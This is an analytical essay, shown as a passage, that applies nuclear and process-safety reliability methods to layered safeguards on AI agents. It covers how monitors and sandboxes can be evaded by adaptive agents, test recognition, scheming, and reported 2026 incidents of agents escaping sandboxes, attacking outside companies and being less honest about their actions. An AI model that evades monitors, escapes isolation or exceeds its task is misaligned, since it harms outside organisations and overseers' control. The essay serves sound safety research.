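Human judgement has not been shown to meet that standard either. People have handled every known false alarm without launching, but there have been far too few alarms to support a figure like one in 100,000. The case for keeping people in the decision is that they can use information the warning system lacks. Petrov thought about how a war would begin, and the officers in 1979 called the sensor sites. Human mistakes may also take longer to become irreversible, which gives others a chance to correct them.

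Governments have so far accepted this case in principle. The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These commitments allow automation of the earlier steps, such as combining sensor data, estimating the likelihood of an attack and suggesting responses. Automating those steps could reduce errors by tired or overloaded staff. It could also leave a president with a few minutes to judge a single machine-made summary. Doctors with more time and less at stake have often accepted wrong answers from automated systems. For the human decision to remain useful as a safety layer, the president's advisers need direct access to the separate sensor readings and enough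 time to question them.

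## Layered safeguards on general-purpose AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program built around a language model that completes tasks by taking actions, such as running code, opening web pages or sending messages. A general-purpose agent has no settled operating profile, because users can give it almost any task. Its developers also cannot easily pair it with a simple checker, since nobody has a short rule that separates harmful actions from useful ones in every setting. They stack several imperfect safeguards instead:

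- *Training* makes the model inclined to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions.
- *Filters* block dangerous requests and answers.
- *Isolation* keeps the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment with little or no access to the outside.
- *Monitoring* uses software, often another language model, to review the agent's actions and raise an alarm.
- *Human approval* makes certain actions wait until a person confirms them.

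Relying on several layers in this way is called *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to it, and ask how much protection it gives.

### Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten

Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than the single technique's failure rate. If they are fully correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the chance is one in ten, which is ten times higher than the single technique's failure rate.

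Real techniques probably fall between these extremes. Suppose one AI model in ten has a hidden trait that makes it harder to keep safe. In every row of the table, each technique still fails on one model in ten overall.

| Chance that a technique fails on a hard model | Chance that it fails on any other model | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 in 4,000 |
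| 0.91 | 0.01 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10 |

In the second row, the techniques still work on almost half of the hard models, but the combined figure is 2.5 million times worse than it would be if the techniques failed independently.

These probabilities are per model, not per demand. If training fails to remove a dangerous tendency, every copy of the model has it. A developer whose techniques fail together on one model in 26 should therefore expect most of its models to be safe and an occasional one to be unsafe wherever people use it, rather than a low, steady rate of accidents across all of them.

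### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making a model safe through its training or design:

- *Human feedback*: people rate the model's outputs, and training favours the outputs they prefer.
- *AI feedback*: another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
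- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and alter them.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system would explain and predict but pursue no goals.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

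They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs so much money or performance that developers avoid it | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model starts feigning good behaviour early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
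| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way | All except Scientist AI | |

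Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are inexpensive and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who combines all three gets much less protection than three independent layers would provide. Scientist AI and amplification have fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by amplification, and they expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

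The paper describes combining debate with representation engineering as more promising, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. The combination still leaves dangerous generalisation uncovered. The paper's discussion treats representation engineering as safe from this problem, but its table and detailed analysis both list it as a weakness, and debate shares it. The paper is also inconsistent about amplification, which its table marks as not prone to deception or collusion, although its text says it may be prone to both.

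Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical. They call it highly exploratory, and they measured no failure rates. They count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a "non-negligible" chance of failing, so one technique could fail 2 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, and both would get the same mark. Readers can't calculate a beta factor from the table. It is more useful as a list of shared causes of failure to investigate, like a list of what two safety layers at a plant can share.

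A less reliable safety technique can be more worth researching than a more reliable one if it fails independently of existing safeguards. Suppose a company's existing safeguards fail on one model in ten. A new technique that fails on only 5 per cent of models overall, but on half of those that defeat the existing safeguards, would lower the combined failure rate to 5 per cent. One that fails on 20 per cent of models, independently of the existing safeguards, would lower it to 2 per cent.

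Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a badly trained model can do. A sandbox does not depend on how a model generalises, so a set of safeguards that includes one is more diverse than any combination of training techniques. But isolation and monitoring have to work even if the agent tries to get around them, which makes the analogy with the gas vessel less apt.

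### A system that adapts to its safeguards

High pressure doesn't look for the weakest valve. Conventional reliability analysis takes for granted that the guarded system does not adapt to its safeguards. The PFD is an average over the operating profile:

PFD = sum over all kinds of demand x of P(x) × m(x)

P(x) is the chance that a demand is of kind x, and m(x) is the chance that the safeguard misses it. The formula gives a fixed number only if P stays the same. If the guarded system shifts towards demands that the safeguard is likely to miss, the PFD rises even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

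Training alone can cause such a shift, even if the model doesn't intend it. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times a month, and a monitor catches 900 of these cases. The developer penalises every case the monitor catches, and the model stops misbehaving in those ways but not in the others. Misbehaviour falls to 100 cases a month, all of which the monitor misses. The developer sees no alarms and, multiplying 100 by the old PFD of 0.1, expects ten missed cases a month instead of the actual 100. Dung and Mai raise a similar concern about representation engineering, which may teach a model to deceive more effectively if developers use it in training.

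A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, warns that models are getting better at recognising tests, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. By the testing formula, 4,600 tests without a failure support a PFD of 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence. If the model recognised 90 per cent of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 460 count, and they support a PFD of 0.01 at the same confidence. The developer would also need to know that those 460 resemble real use.

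The hardest case is an agent that searches for a way past its safeguards. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of the kinds of harmful action an agent could take and catches the rest. An agent that chooses among them at random gets past the monitor one time in 100, but one that can identify the blind spot gets past it nearly every time. If a second monitor has an unrelated blind spot of the same size, both monitors miss only one kind of action in 10,000. That is excellent protection against accidents, but it stops a capable searcher only if the agent cannot find and use any of the actions that both monitors miss.

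The response to an alarm matters as much as the chance of raising one. An agent that can keep trying at random has a 95 per cent chance of getting past the first monitor within 300 attempts. If the developer stops the agent at the first alarm, that chance falls to 1 per cent, but if the developer restarts the task with a new copy of the agent, the attempts continue.

A PFD for a safeguard on an AI agent can still be meaningful, but only for a particular model with a particular knowledge of its safeguards and a limited number of attempts. A more capable model needs a new figure. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson asks what happens once a model is better at leaving a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. OpenAI also recognises the problem in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lists "Undermining Safeguards"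 and "Sandbagging" (intentional underperformance) among the capabilities that could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking.

Security engineers have long dealt with opponents who adapt. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the *design basis threat*, which specifies the attackers a defence must withstand. A safety claim based on this threat concerns what an attacker can do rather than how often a layer fails. To apply this approach to an AI agent, developers would have to know the model's abilities before choosing the defence, but they often discover them only after training.

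Some safety arguments still hold under adaptation because they don't depend on a safeguard detecting anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is stronger than a calculation showing that an explosion is unlikely. The case of an agent on a computer with no network hardware is somewhat similar, although the agent could still affect the outside world through the people who use its output.

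### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

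The test relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another, and both kinds of isolation failed. Monitoring did not stop the attack in time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

In *AI #178*, an issue of his newsletter, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of presenting the attack largely as a problem of weak sandboxes and supervision. He says the root cause is training that leads models to complete tasks by any means, including means they have reason to know the user would not want. He wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Either motive fits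 Mowshowitz's broader explanation, and the sandbox was at fault in both cases.

Process engineers give a safety layer no credit if its own failure causes the event that the other layers must stop. When an agent attacks an outside company, its training has already failed, so the developer cannot count training as a defence. Suppose a developer assumes that each of the five layers fails one time in ten and multiplies these rates to get a combined failure chance of one in 100,000. Removing training raises that to one in 10,000. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, with the same tendency to put the task first, it may deserve no credit either, which would raise the chance to one in 1,000. Using a different company's model as the monitor would help only partly, because language models share many of their errors.

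The attack also involved hundreds of copies of the same system, which a developer cannot treat as independent channels. If one copy fails to respect a restriction, the others are likely to fail in the same way, and the copies could also communicate. The attack is a real case of AI systems cooperating against restrictions, which Dung and Mai had discussed as a hypothesis, but it is not evidence that a monitor has colluded with the agents it was watching.

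Anthropic had a clearer case of common-cause failure. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The breaches involved three different models, so changing the model gave no protection against a mistake in the test environment. Such a mistake can also defeat training, because a model that treats its targets as simulated is less likely to hold back, and the isolation meant to make the test harmless is missing too.

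Later failures affected the last layers. In September an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to a press report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions another recent incident, where a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Developers need a kill switch only after other layers have failed, so they have few chances to estimate its PFD from real use. Like a shutdown valve, it needs regular tests under realistic conditions.

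One layer, internal testing, did work. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. If it trains against the behaviour those tests revealed, it will need different tests to find out whether the training removed the problem or only the signs of it.

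Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that the two companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to leave sandboxes and evade monitoring. A record of that size could show which layers tend to fail together, much as near misses inform aviation safety. It could not show the overall failure rate, because it contains only the incidents that a layer detected or a victim noticed.

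### What developers claim

Developers give numbers for how bad an accident would be and how often models misbehave in tests, but describe the acceptable level of risk mostly in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition doesn't say how often such an event would be tolerable. After Robinson resigned, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). That statement can't be tested without knowing what counts as managing a model safely.

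Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. This figure resembles a demand rate, since it measures how often the model tries to escape, not how often the sandbox fails. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and the model tries to escape in the same share of them. The sandbox would face 15,000 attempts a day. To limit escapes to one every ten years, it could fail on at most one attempt in 55 million, a limit more than 500 times stricter than that of the strictest SIL. Testers may choose situations that provoke escape attempts, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. Even if it were a thousand times lower, the sandbox would need SIL 4.

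Researchers have sketched arguments with a more explicit number. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes what a developer would have to show about a system trained by debate:

1. Training has brought the debate game close to a stable state in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In that state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
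3. The fraction stays below a stated limit, ε, while the system continues to learn in use.
4. The system's setting can tolerate mistakes at that rate.

The third claim addresses the problem of a component that keeps changing. The fourth determines where the argument is useful. If ε is 0.001 and the system gives a million answers a day, it may make 1,000 mistakes a day. That may be acceptable for a research assistant whose work people check, but not for an agent that could cause a disaster with one wrong action. A small ε is also little reassurance if the mistakes are concentrated on the most important questions.

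In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to make a safety case for training new models. Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and the chatbot incident during training, so a safety case made only at release would come too late. Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the proposal would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, though he does not know whether it would be enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

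### Setting a number for tolerable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies decide how likely a given harm can acceptably be, and use this to limit the capabilities a model may have without further safeguards. It recommends that companies rely mainly on the capability limits for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the ways a system could cause harm, assign each a band of likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating.

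HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year for accidents with 50 or more deaths shows what a numerical target might look like. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the chance of an accident that killed 5,000 people would have to be below one in 500,000 a year. If AI agents created ten situations a year that could lead to such an accident, all the safeguards together could fail in at most one in five million of them.

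Doubt about the model's motives makes that figure very hard to justify. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* considers *scheming*, in which a model hides its aims and works against its developers. A developer may think there is an 80 per cent chance that scheming isn't a problem and still have no good way to find out. Suppose the safeguards fail one time in ten million if the model isn't scheming and one time in 100 if it is:

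0.8 × 0.0000001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

This is 10,000 times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the second term, so further improving the safeguards against honest mistakes would hardly change the total. The developer would gain far more from evidence about scheming, or from safeguards that still work against it.

Testing can miss problems even without scheming. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be three in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that could mean 300 failures.

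In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should not rely on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. Forecasters have no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, they argue, so their figures are guesses that look like measurements. This objection applies strongly to the 20 per cent in the example above, but less to the rate at which agents test their sandboxes, because developers can count those tests. Reporting the two kinds of number separately would be more honest than combining them into a single total.

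Regulators would also need people and methods to check the numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI policy proposal for specifying obligations in more detail than measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies. Anthropic has proposed government testing modelled on the American aviation regulator. That regulator's limit of one in a billion came from decades of accident statistics, and no comparable statistics exist for AI agents.

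### Whether nuclear and aviation methods transfer

Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned. He told WBOI that an airport mechanic can sleep badly and tick the wrong box without causing a disaster, because other safeguards catch the mistake. He thinks AI companies have nothing like this and rely on fixing problems after they appear. According to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he calls for "something much closer to perfection the first time" and says that AI companies do not know how to achieve it, but "other people do".

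Robinson is largely right about ordinary human error. A second engineer and an automatic connection check before each test might have caught the mistakes in Anthropic's test environments, and neither would have required new science. But people who run nuclear plants do not know how to make a model behave well when nobody is watching. Robinson accepts this, since he also calls for new science on that problem.

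Austin Long objects that the science these methods need is missing. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* treats nuclear risk assessment as an example of a safety case built on a mature science. Analysts can calculate how fast a reactor heats up without cooling and at what temperature its fuel is damaged, and they have failure records for pumps and valves. They combine these in event trees to estimate how often a core will be damaged. By contrast, no theory yet lets an AI developer calculate from a model's training what it will do in a new situation.

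Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list several premises of traditional safety cases that AI systems break:

- Engineers specify what a conventional system will do, but developers discover many of a model's abilities after training.
- Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare a model's output with, so they argue that it is no worse than an existing system.
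- A company that builds on another firm's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice.

Lee and colleagues still want safety cases, but with templates that companies update as models change. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also keeps established principles, such as judging safety in context and matching effort to risk, and adds the new hazards of advanced models. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* is more pessimistic. It doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification, or can do so before advanced AI is in wide use.

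Bloomfield and Rushby's account helps to locate the disagreement. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Identify the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements cover the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build the system and verify that it meets the requirements.
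8. Make the overall safety case.

The first five are hard for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. The sixth and seventh are hard because nobody understands in detail how the model works. Long's objection applies mainly to those two. A company that deploys an agent in one hospital or power station can still carry out the first five, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers study representative uses like these instead of considering only the worst imaginable ones.

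They examined corporate and national safety frameworks in 2024 and, apart from one research proposal, found only weak assurance, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model itself. They compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They recommend independent guards and diverse backups, and warn that trying harder with everyday methods will not produce a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

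In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan put less weight on making the model itself safe. They argue that many defences belong outside it, because a model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, while an email provider can look for signs of fraud across many messages. They favour overlapping safeguards and *resilience*, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Defences run by other organisations are also less likely to share a developer's mistakes. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

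Resilience works only for harm that leaves time to recover. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for recovery, but they distinguish recoverable losses from irreversible ones, such as the release of a secret. Robinson most fears an irreversible loss of control, which he considers much worse than any single reactor meltdown. If an agent's worst possible mistake is corrupting a database that has a backup, its developer can reasonably rely on monitoring and repair. But if an agent could disable its own monitoring and copy itself elsewhere, the safeguards have to work the first time, and the developer needs evidence that they will before the agent runs.
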